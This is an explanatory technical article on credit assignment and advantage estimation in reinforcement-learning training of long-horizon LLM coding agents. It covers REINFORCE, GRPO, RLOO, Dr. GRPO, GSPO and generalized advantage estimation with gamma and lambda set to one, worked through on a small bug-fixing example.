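# One reward for a whole trajectory: credit assignment and undiscounted advantage estimation in training long-horizon LLM agents

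## What are the agent, its trajectory and its reward?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It searches files, runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a check scores the result, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. On long tasks, the score usually arrives once, at the end, after the model has written thousands of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each token, or stretch of tokens, contributed to that score.

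This training is part of post-training, the phase in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into imitation of example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check such as a test suite or an exact match with a known answer. Training coding agents against tests belongs to the third category.

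### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation the learner faces, an action is what it does next, and the policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a language model. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The next state is the current state with the sampled token appended, so the only randomness is in the sampling.

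Tools complicate this because the result of a command depends on files and processes that the agent cannot fully see. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the true state of the software as hidden and let the policy act on the history, which consists of the bug description and every command and output so far. That history is the model's context, and in practice it serves as the state.

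A turn is one stretch of model output, usually some reasoning and then a tool call, up to the next tool output. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including every turn and tool output from the prompt to the final state. The model reads the tool outputs but does not write them, so training has to treat them differently from the model's own output. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to repair software, gives prompts and tool outputs zero weight in the training objective. An error message can still affect everything the agent does after reading it, but the model is not trained to produce the message itself.

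### How long a trajectory is

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The origin of these figures is unclear. The survey credits them to RAGEN, a system for training agents, but the main experiments in *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) stopped at 5 turns and used small puzzles and a simulated shop. The token count also looks more like a limit than an average, since 131,072 (2^17) is a common limit on context length. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) set exactly that limit for a software-engineering run, covering the prompt and all the turns of an attempt together.

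The turn count is better supported. Late in training, the agents of Liufu and colleagues averaged 60 to 62 tool-calling turns per attempt. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports averages between 12 and 62 turns for most of the agents and benchmarks it covers. Mean contexts were longest on SWE-bench Pro, at 69,000 to 80,000 tokens. The mean trajectory in *Interlock* (2026) has 84,293 tokens, 27.6 turns and 42.1 tool calls, because one turn can hold several calls. *SWE-Universe* (2026) allows up to 200 turns in training.

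The model does not write most of these tokens. In Liufu and colleagues' work, the agents wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per attempt, and the rest of the context held the prompt and tool outputs. The model's share is even smaller when counting every token it processes, because the surrounding software resends the accumulated context with each call. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that run for hours, reports a median of 7.6 million tokens per trial when counted this way, and the models wrote about 0.5% of all tokens processed.

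Credit assignment concerns only the tokens the model wrote. A coding attempt need not contain more of these than a solution to a hard mathematics problem. Zhang gives 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more for competition mathematics, all in a single turn. The coding attempt differs in that an environment interrupts it sixty times, and each interruption can change what the model should do next.

### The reward

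Golubev and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 if its final patch (its set of code edits) passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Earlier steps receive no reward. A single score at the end of the trajectory is called an outcome reward, and this one is verifiable because a program computes it.

A verifiable reward can still be wrong. Golubev and colleagues ran candidate tests 50 times and discarded tasks whose results varied between runs, because a flaky test makes the reward depend partly on luck. A reward can also be wrong because the tests cover too little. Liufu and colleagues describe two patches for the same crash in the web framework Django. Both passed the test for the reported bug, but one broke 30 other tests. A reward based only on the test for the reported bug would have scored the two patches equally.

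Real systems also tend to add other terms to the pass-or-fail reward. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows once an attempt passes a set number of turns, and Liufu and colleagues directly penalize the tokens of messages with invalid tool calls. These terms discourage particular bad behaviors, but the optimizer still gets only one bit of information about whether the agent's approach to the bug was any good.

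### A small coding task

Suppose a coding agent has to fix one bug. The repository contains a failing test that the agent may read, and the reward depends on whether the fix passes a hidden test suite. The agent passes in 25% of its attempts. In half of them, it reads the failing test first and succeeds with probability 0.4. In the other half, it guesses at a fix and succeeds with probability 0.1. After reading the test, the agent is equally likely to start by editing the wrong file, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.2, or the right file, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.6.

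Each of these success chances is a value, the expected reward from a point in the trajectory onward if the current policy continues. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action at the same point. Here, the advantage equals the value after the action minus the value before it.

| Point in the attempt | Share of attempts | Value | Advantage of the last choice |
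|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0.25 | none yet |
| Has read the failing test | 50% | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Has guessed | 50% | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Has read, then edited the right file | 25% | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Has read, then edited the wrong file | 25% | 0.20 | −0.20 |

A state's value depends on the policy as well as the task. If the agent learned to pick the right file every time after reading the test, the value of having read it would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the bug and the tests stayed the same.

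The optimizer has access only to attempts and their rewards, not to this table, and the rewards are a poor guide to whether a single choice was good. In 5% of attempts, or one in five of all the passes, the agent reads the test, edits the wrong file, recovers and passes. In another 10% of attempts, it reads the test and edits the right file but still fails.

### From reward to weight

A policy gradient method turns rewards into changes to the model. It computes the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the average reward rises:

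$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and J for the average reward. π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to the action it took in that state, and the average is over the model's own attempts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes that action more likely in that state, and the weight w sets how far to move the parameters. A positive weight raises the log-probability of the sampled token and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the weight's size. Since the probabilities at each position sum to one, the other tokens together lose whatever probability the sampled token gains.

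The simplest method, REINFORCE, weights each token by the return, which is the sum of rewards still to come. With one reward at the end, the return at every token is the final 1 or 0. The update therefore pushes up the probability of every token in a passing attempt with the same weight, and failing attempts change nothing. This gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

The coding task shows how noisy the gradient estimate from a single attempt is. Suppose the agent's first choice, to read or to guess, is controlled by one logit, the usual parameter for a two-way choice, and raising it makes reading more likely. When the two choices are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for reading and −0.5 for guessing. The true slope of the average reward is 0.075. One attempt gives an estimate of +0.5 if the agent read and passed, −0.5 if it guessed and passed,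 and 0 if it failed. These estimates average 0.075, but their variance is 0.057, so their standard deviation is about three times the slope.

Subtracting a baseline, or reference number, from the reward makes the estimates less noisy. The obvious choice here is the average reward, 0.25. A pass then has weight +0.75 and a failure −0.25, so failures also affect the update. The estimates still average 0.075, but their variance falls to 0.041. The average stays the same because subtracting a constant changes the weight of every sampled action equally, and the effects cancel on average over the policy's own samples. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action it helps to weight. Considerable noise remains. In 35% of attempts, the agent reads and fails or guesses and passes, and the update makes reading less likely.

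There are two common sources for a baseline. One is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, as in the methods GRPO and RLOO. The other is a critic, a second trained model that predicts the value at each point of the trajectory. A critic's predictions can also replace part of the observed outcome, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is the usual way to mix them with the observed reward.

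That substitution introduces a different kind of error, called bias. An estimate has high variance if it varies widely from one attempt to the next, and it is biased if its average is wrong. Suppose a critic puts the value after reading the test at 0.3, when the true value is 0.4, and training uses that prediction in place of the final reward. Reading then gets a weight of 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 in every attempt, whatever happens later, when the correct weight is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Averaging over more attempts would reduce variance, but only a better critic would remove this error. Yang and colleagues describe the observed return as unbiased but high in variance.

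### What counts as one action

So far, "action" has meant a token in one place and a whole choice, such as reading a test, in another. Both uses are legitimate. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a library of training environments for agents, distinguishes three definitions of an action, and the same attempt has a very different length under each. The counts below are for an attempt with 62 turns and 16,200 model-written tokens, the averages that Liufu and colleagues report for the last ten steps they compare.

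| One action is | Length of the episode | Where the attempt can have a value |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 16,200 actions | Before every token |
| One response (a turn) | 62 actions | Before every turn |
| The whole interaction | 1 action | At the prompt only |

Treating each token as an action matches how the model generates text, but it makes episodes very long, and it is hard to decide what reward a single token deserves. Liu and colleagues note that successful methods that define actions this way tend to rely on one outcome reward.

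If each response is one action, a mathematics question that the model answers in one go is an episode of length one, while an agent's episode has as many steps as it has turns. Methods that judge an action by comparing several samples from the same point are hard to apply to these longer episodes, because they would need fresh completions from every turn, and then from every turn of those completions. Liu and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of turns.

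Many agent-training projects avoid that problem by treating the whole interaction as a single action. Wang and colleagues, for instance, optimize the entire trajectory as one unit. Liu and colleagues list two limitations of this approach. It cannot use rewards for individual turns, because there is only one action to reward. The discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, is also in effect fixed at one, because a single-step episode has no delay.

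All three definitions of an action produce the same policy gradient if every token gets the same weight, because the log-probability of a response or a whole trajectory is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradients can differ once the weights vary within an attempt. In the attempt where the agent reads the test, edits the wrong file and still passes, turn-level advantages would be +0.15 for the reading and −0.20 for the edit. If the whole interaction is one action and the baseline is 0.25, both turns get +0.75.

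## How does one reward at the end reach every token?

A coding attempt gets its reward after the last token, but that reward affects how training changes the probability of every token the model wrote. Training raises the average reward by making rewarded trajectories more likely, and a trajectory's probability is a product with one factor for each of those tokens.

### The REINFORCE gradient for a final reward

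Let τ be a trajectory of T actions with reward R(τ). Lambert writes its probability as

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the chance of starting from this task. The factors π are the model's probabilities for its own tokens, and the remaining factors describe the environment, including what each command prints. The average reward J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible trajectories. Only p depends on the parameters θ, so the gradient of J is the sum of R(τ)∇p(τ). The identity ∇p = p∇log p turns that sum back into an average over attempts that the model actually makes:

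$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second step works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the task and the environment do not contain θ. Training therefore needs no model of the command line or the test suite, and the reward can come from any program that returns a number.

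R(τ) stands outside the sum, so it multiplies every token's gradient equally. The return in REINFORCE, also called the reward-to-go, leaves out rewards that came before a token, because the token cannot have affected them. With a single undiscounted reward at the end, there are none to leave out:

$$G_t = 0 + \dots + 0 + R(\tau) = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every } t$$

### Masking the tool outputs

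The derivation also explains why tool outputs get zero weight in training. The environment produces them, so their probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters and contribute nothing to the gradient. The training code therefore applies a mask that multiplies each token's loss term by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 otherwise. Without the mask, file listings and test logs would supply most of the terms in the update.

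*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the mask in two places when training search agents. It applies one advantage to every model-written token in an attempt, and it divides the loss by the number of model-written tokens. If an attempt has 16,000 model-written tokens in an 80,000-token context, dividing by the full context instead would shrink its update fivefold, and a command that printed a long log would shrink it further.

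Their agents also replace the history with a summary when the context fills up. This splits the attempt into several segments, each with its own context. The same advantage still applies to every segment, including the summary tokens.

### Three group baselines

Suppose the agent from the coding task makes four attempts at the bug and one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Three common methods turn them into advantages by comparing each attempt with the rest of the group. They are REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced. For attempt i in a group of G, with mean reward r̄ and standard deviation σ:

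$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

| Method | Baseline for the pass | Baseline for a failure | Weight on the pass | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

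The GRPO row uses the population standard deviation, 0.433. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. Within this group, the methods differ only in scale, since the pass's advantage is always three times a failure's in magnitude.

RLOO leaves an attempt's own reward out of its baseline, so the baseline does not depend on that attempt's actions and adds no bias. The group mean includes that reward, so it adds a slight bias, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison point out in *LE CRITIQUE* (2026).

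Including an attempt's own reward in the group mean does little harm. That reward makes up 1/G of the mean, so the average gradient is multiplied by (G − 1)/G and keeps its direction. With groups of four, Dr. GRPO's estimate of the slope for reading the test averages 0.056, while the true slope is 0.075. The factor is the same for every task, so a higher learning rate compensates for it.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because σ differs between tasks. Questions that the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly have a small σ, so dividing by it raises their weight, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If a share q of a group passes, Dr. GRPO puts a total weight of q(1 − q) per attempt on the passes and the same amount, with a minus sign, on the failures. That product is σ², and GRPO divides it by σ, which leaves σ. In a group of eight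 with a single pass, the total is 44% of what it would be with four passes under Dr. GRPO, and 66% under GRPO. Both methods still give the most weight to evenly split groups.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on the same identity and tests it in a simulation of 6,000 artificial tasks with realistic difficulty levels. Tasks with solve rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and a modestly lower 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. Lambert adds that removing the division also has a drawback, since a hard question with one correct attempt may be where the model has most to learn.

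RLOO and Dr. GRPO optimize a different objective from GRPO. They follow the gradient of the success rate p, averaged over prompts. With large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin(√p), a function that is steepest when p is near 0 or 1.

### Averaging over tokens or over attempts

A batch produces one loss term per model-written token, and the code has to combine these terms into one number. The derivation sums the terms within each attempt. Most code also divides by a length, and the choice of length determines how much a long attempt counts.

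Suppose the passing attempt and two of the failures have 10,000 model-written tokens each, and the third failure has 40,000 because the agent repeats steps without making progress. The table uses Dr. GRPO's advantages, 0.75 for the pass and −0.25 for each failure, and gives the weight per token in millionths.

| The code divides by | Each token of the pass | Each token of a short failure | Each token of the long failure | Long failure's share of all weight |
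|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt's own length (original GRPO) | 18.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 | 17% |
| All tokens in the group | 10.7 | −3.6 | −3.6 | 44% |
| A fixed maximum, here 40,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 4.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 44% |

Dividing by each attempt's own length makes every attempt count equally, but it has the same effect as replacing the reward with (R − b)/length, where b is the baseline. That reward favors short successes over long ones and long failures over short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues identify this as one cause of the growing answer lengths that developers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. In their experiments, removing both of GRPO's divisions kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer without hurting reasoning performance.

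*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a form of fine-tuning that used both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than one that used only correct answers, as one would expect from the bias.

Some implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm with a critic) have the same problem as GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked several popular open-source versions, and all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

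Dividing by all tokens in the group or by a fixed maximum stops long failures from getting a smaller penalty per token, but it lets a few very long attempts dominate an update. The fixed maximum also avoids a problem with dividing by the group's total length, where a single long attempt lowers the weight of every other attempt in the group. Lambert says the best choice depends on the setup, and warns that the balance between short and long sequences can flip when the code accumulates gradients over several small batches.

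### Probability ratios

The REINFORCE formula averages over attempts by the current policy, but in practice a slightly different policy produced them. Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team separate two causes in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025). The first is staleness, which arises because developers often split a large batch into several updates, and the policy has already changed by the second update. The second is a numerical mismatch, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

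Importance sampling is the standard correction. It multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. GRPO does this token by token:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It also uses PPO's clipping rule. A token with a positive advantage gets no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. The weights within an attempt are therefore equal only on the first update of a batch, and only if the numerical mismatch is negligible. On later updates, they differ according to how far each token's probability has moved, which does not measure how much the token helped.

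The exact correction for a whole attempt is the product of all its token ratios, and that number is unusable for long attempts. If the logarithm of the ratio averages just 0.0003 per token, the product over 16,200 tokens is about 129. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, take the geometric mean instead:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t\right)^{1/T}$$

In the example, s is 1.0003. GSPO weights every token in the response by this one ratio and clips whole responses. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization", which introduced the method, argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. It also argues that a token ratio cannot correct the next-token distribution, since it rests on a single sample from it, and that it only adds noise that builds up with length.

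"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks (experts). After each update, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed, which made the token ratios change abruptly. GRPO needed Routing Replay, a workaround that reuses the old choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without it and reached higher accuracy for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

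Five months later, the Qwen team's December paper gave token ratios a firmer footing. Write each ratio as 1 + δ, where δ is small. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is the gradient of the token-level objective. Token ratios are therefore a first-order approximation to the exact correction, and the two agree completely when the current and old policies are identical.

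Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the idea on 4,096 mathematics problems, again with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method with one update per batch. Training collapsed quickly without the correction for numerical mismatch. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which supports the case against it. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay.

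The approximation is accurate only when the sum of the deviations is small, and over a long attempt that sum can be large even if each deviation is small. In the example with a true ratio of 129, the approximation gives about 5.9. Deviations of mixed sign largely cancel, so the error may be much smaller in real cases, but the experiments covered only single mathematics answers of up to 65,536 tokens and no agents with tools.

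GSPO's ratio is no closer to the exact correction, since it is 1.0003 when the product is 129. GSPO's success may instead come mostly from clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a GSPO-style method with and without the sequence ratio, keeping the clipping in both, and the training curves mostly overlapped. This was a preliminary test on mathematics with one model.

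With clipping, the ratio for a rare but important token can leave the allowed range early, and the token then gets no gradient. Lambert describes an alternative, CISPO, that caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient.

None of these ratios distinguishes good steps from bad ones. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating an entire reasoning trace as one unit. The GSPO paper already offers a variant for multi-turn training that keeps the shared ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. Using this variant still requires a way to compute those advantages.

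### Whether a uniform weight assigns credit

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that GRPO provides no credit assignment within a trajectory, and Yin and colleagues call its credit coarse. This is plainly right for a single trajectory. In the attempt that recovered from a wrong edit, the reading and that edit both got +0.75.

Over many attempts, the average weight on an edit depends on which file the agent edits. Among attempts in which the agent has read the test, it passes 60% of the time after editing the right file and 20% after editing the wrong one. With a constant baseline b, the average weight is therefore 0.6 − b on the right edit and 0.2 − b on the wrong edit.

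| Baseline | Average weight on the right edit | Average weight on the wrong edit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The gap between the two weights is 0.4 in every row, and only this gap matters, because raising the probability of one edit lowers that of the other. When both weights are positive, the edit with the larger weight still becomes more likely and the other less likely. If a single logit controls the choice of file, its average gradient is 0.05 with any of these baselines, the same as with the true advantages of +0.20 and −0.20.

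The right edit also gains on the wrong one under all three group methods, but the size of the gap differs. In groups of four, the gap is 0.4 under RLOO and 0.3 under Dr. GRPO, because Dr. GRPO includes an attempt's own reward in the baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which raises the gap to about 0.66.

The same reasoning covers tokens that make no difference. If the agent is equally likely to pass whether it writes "Let me check the test" or "I'll check the test", the gap between the two phrasings' average weights is zero. Training on any one attempt still raises or lowers the probability of the phrasing used, along with everything else the agent wrote, but these changes are noise that cancels only on average.

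So uniform weighting assigns credit by comparing attempts rather than by inspecting any one of them. This requires the agent to try both alternatives, since an edit it never makes has no outcomes to average. It also requires enough attempts to average out luck, and longer trajectories need more because they add noise.

### What the shared reward loses

In the coding task, 75% of attempts fail, and in 40% of those failures the agent read the test first. In a group with one pass in four, GRPO gives reading the test a weight of −0.58 in each such failure, although its true advantage is +0.15. Similarly, 40% of the passing attempts include a guess or an edit to the wrong file, which training reinforces. Each update uses a finite batch, so some of these errors get into the model and later batches have to undo them.

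A group produces no update when every attempt in it gets the same reward, because each reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a task with success rate p, this happens in a fraction pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ of groups of size G.

| Success rate | Groups of 4 without signal | Groups of 8 without signal | Groups of 16 without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
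| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

These silent groups do not bias RLOO, because the average over all groups, including those that contribute zero, is still the correct gradient. But they waste compute, especially when each attempt takes sixty turns. The waste is worst on the hardest tasks, where a developer most wants the agent to improve. Larger groups help, but at a 1% success rate even groups of 16 are usually silent.

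A group whose attempts all earn the same reward gives no training signal, but it can still contain useful information. For example, one of eight failed attempts may have found the right file while the others never opened it. The final reward is the same for all eight. A reward for partial progress could distinguish them, if it were reliable.

### Credit through shared openings

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) argue that GRPO already scores intermediate steps. They prove that whenever attempts in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model, which rates each step of an attempt separately.

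For example, suppose two of the four attempts at the coding task open with identical tokens that read the failing test. One of them passes and the other fails. The remaining two attempts guess and fail. The shared tokens occur in the same context, so they have the same gradient in both attempts, and their weights add up. With Dr. GRPO's advantages, the sum is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, or 0.25 per attempt. A grader that scored the reading at 0.5, the average reward of the two attempts that share it, and subtracted the group mean of 0.25 would produce the same update. The guesses each get an advantage of −0.25.

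The proof shows that the result is exact when each batch is used for one update, so that all probability ratios equal 1, and the loss is averaged over all tokens in the group. The result is another way to describe the same GRPO update and adds no new information to it, but it shows how the averaging from the previous example happens within a single group.

How much this matters depends on how far attempts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. But a single shared opening token counts as overlap, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of an attempt benefits. The share of overlapping tokens rose sharply as training converged.

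Long agent attempts are a less favorable case because prefixes must match exactly, including tool outputs. Once two attempts differ by one token, their prefixes never match again. By the sixtieth turn, each attempt almost certainly has a prefix that no other attempt shares, so its tokens get the plain outcome weight.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden scores. In their example, three attempts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while three others earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so GRPO pushes it down, and does so three times over, even though it led to the best attempt. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of attempts that share it. (This λ labels a set of attempts and has nothing to do with the GAE parameter.)

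The fix, λ-GRPO, beat GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, though many of the differences are within the reported error margins. All four λ-GRPO runs also reached higher validation accuracy than GRPO in fewer steps.

The repeated counting is probably not a mistake. A policy gradient should count a step as often as the policy takes it, and dividing by that number changes the objective. In Sullivan and Koller's toy experiment, a small model walks through a tree of left-or-right choices. In one version, a single path earns +1, all other paths with the same first step earn −1, and every path on the other side earns 0.7. After training, GRPO took the best path 0% of the time and λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. But a policy that chooses at random earns an average of −0.75 after the first step toward the best path, so the true gradient also points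 away from that step. GRPO estimated the step's value correctly, but it failed because following the gradient from that starting point leads to the wrong side of the tree. More accurate credit for each step would not have changed that.

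## What remains of advantage estimation when gamma and lambda are both one?

Group baselines give every token in an attempt the same weight. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) instead uses a critic's predictions to give each token its own weight. It has two settings, the discount factor γ (gamma) and the GAE parameter λ (lambda). When both are one, the critic's later predictions cancel, and a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

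### Temporal-difference errors

GAE is built from temporal-difference (TD) errors. A TD error compares the critic's prediction before an action with the reward and the new prediction one action later. If V(s) is the critic's prediction in state s and r is the reward for the action, the error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With an outcome reward, r is zero until the last action. If γ is also one, every TD error before the last is the change in the critic's prediction. The last error is R − V(s_T), because no reward remains after the attempt ends.

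A single TD error can already serve as an advantage estimate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that its average equals the advantage if the critic is exact. This estimate bootstraps, since it uses the critic's next prediction in place of the reward that eventually arrives. An estimate can also wait k actions before bootstrapping, which amounts to adding up k TD errors. GAE averages over every possible wait, with weight (1 − λ)λ^(k−1) on a wait of k actions, and the average simplifies to

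$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, only the first error counts. As λ rises, the estimate takes in more of what happened later in the attempt.

### Undiscounted and unbootstrapped

The parameters γ and λ have different roles, although the formula multiplies them together. Because γ also appears inside each TD error, it determines which return GAE estimates. In that return, a reward that arrives k actions later counts only γ^k times as much. The parameter λ determines how far the estimate relies on the critic, without changing the return being estimated.

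Schulman and colleagues point out that a γ below one biases the gradient however accurate the critic is, while a λ below one biases it only if the critic is inaccurate.

The coding task shows both effects. Suppose every attempt has three actions: the agent reads the test or guesses, edits a file, and finishes the work. With γ = 0.9 and an exact critic, the advantage of reading the test falls from +0.15 to +0.12, and the advantage of editing the wrong file shrinks from −0.20 to −0.18. A better critic could not restore the original numbers, because this one is already exact for the discounted return.

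Lowering λ has no such effect on the average advantages when the critic is exact. The later TD errors then average to zero, so shrinking them only reduces noise. After the wrong edit, for example, the value is 0.2. The agent passes 20% of the time, which gives a last error of +0.8, and fails 80% of the time, which gives −0.2. If the critic is wrong, the later errors partly correct its mistakes, and shrinking them weakens the correction.

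A method can therefore be undiscounted (γ = 1) and still bootstrap (λ below one). Writing out GAE for a single outcome reward with γ = 1 makes this visible:

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward's coefficient shrinks with distance, as it would under a discount, but the weight it loses goes to the critic's later predictions, so the coefficients still add up to one. Under a discount, they would add up to less than one.

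### Why the errors telescope

With γ and λ both one, GAE is the plain sum of the remaining TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big] + \dots + \big[R - V(s_T)\big] = R - V(s_t)$$

Every prediction after s_t appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the final reward R minus the prediction at s_t. If the environment also gives rewards or penalties before the end, R becomes the sum of the rewards still to come.

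The same cancellation simplifies the critic's training target. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, note that many implementations train the critic toward its old prediction plus the GAE estimate. When gamma and lambda are both one, this target is V(s_t) + R − V(s_t) = R, so the critic learns to predict the final reward from every point in the attempt.

When λ is below one, the target includes the critic's own older predictions, so its mistakes can spread. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after the wrong edit, where the true value is 0.2, and is exact elsewhere. At λ = 0, the target for the state after reading the test is the critic's prediction after the edit, which averages (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, although the true value is 0.4. At λ = 1, the target is the final reward, which averages 0.4 regardless of the critic's predictions after either edit.

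Developers can choose λ separately for the critic and the policy. Schulman and colleagues trained their critic on full observed returns while testing lower values of λ for the policy. They also tried the bootstrapped target for the critic and noticed no difference in performance.

### An attempt that recovers from a wrong edit

In an example attempt, the agent reads the failing test, edits the wrong file, recovers and passes. With exact values, the TD errors and advantages are as follows.

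| | Reads the test | Edits the wrong file | Recovers and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the action | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Value after it, or final reward | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| TD error | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | +0.75 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | +0.68 | +0.56 | +0.80 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.80 |

At λ = 0, the wrong edit gets its true advantage of −0.20, and the recovery gets all the credit for turning a likely failure into a pass. At λ = 1, the wrong edit gets +0.60, so training on this attempt makes the mistake more likely.

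That is the right answer only on average. When the agent fails after the wrong edit, as it does 80% of the time, the edit's advantage is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The average over attempts is

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times (-0.4) = -0.2$$

which is the true advantage. An exact critic does not stop λ = 1 from reinforcing mistakes in lucky attempts. It only makes the reinforcement smaller than under a constant baseline of 0.25, where the wrong edit would get +0.75.

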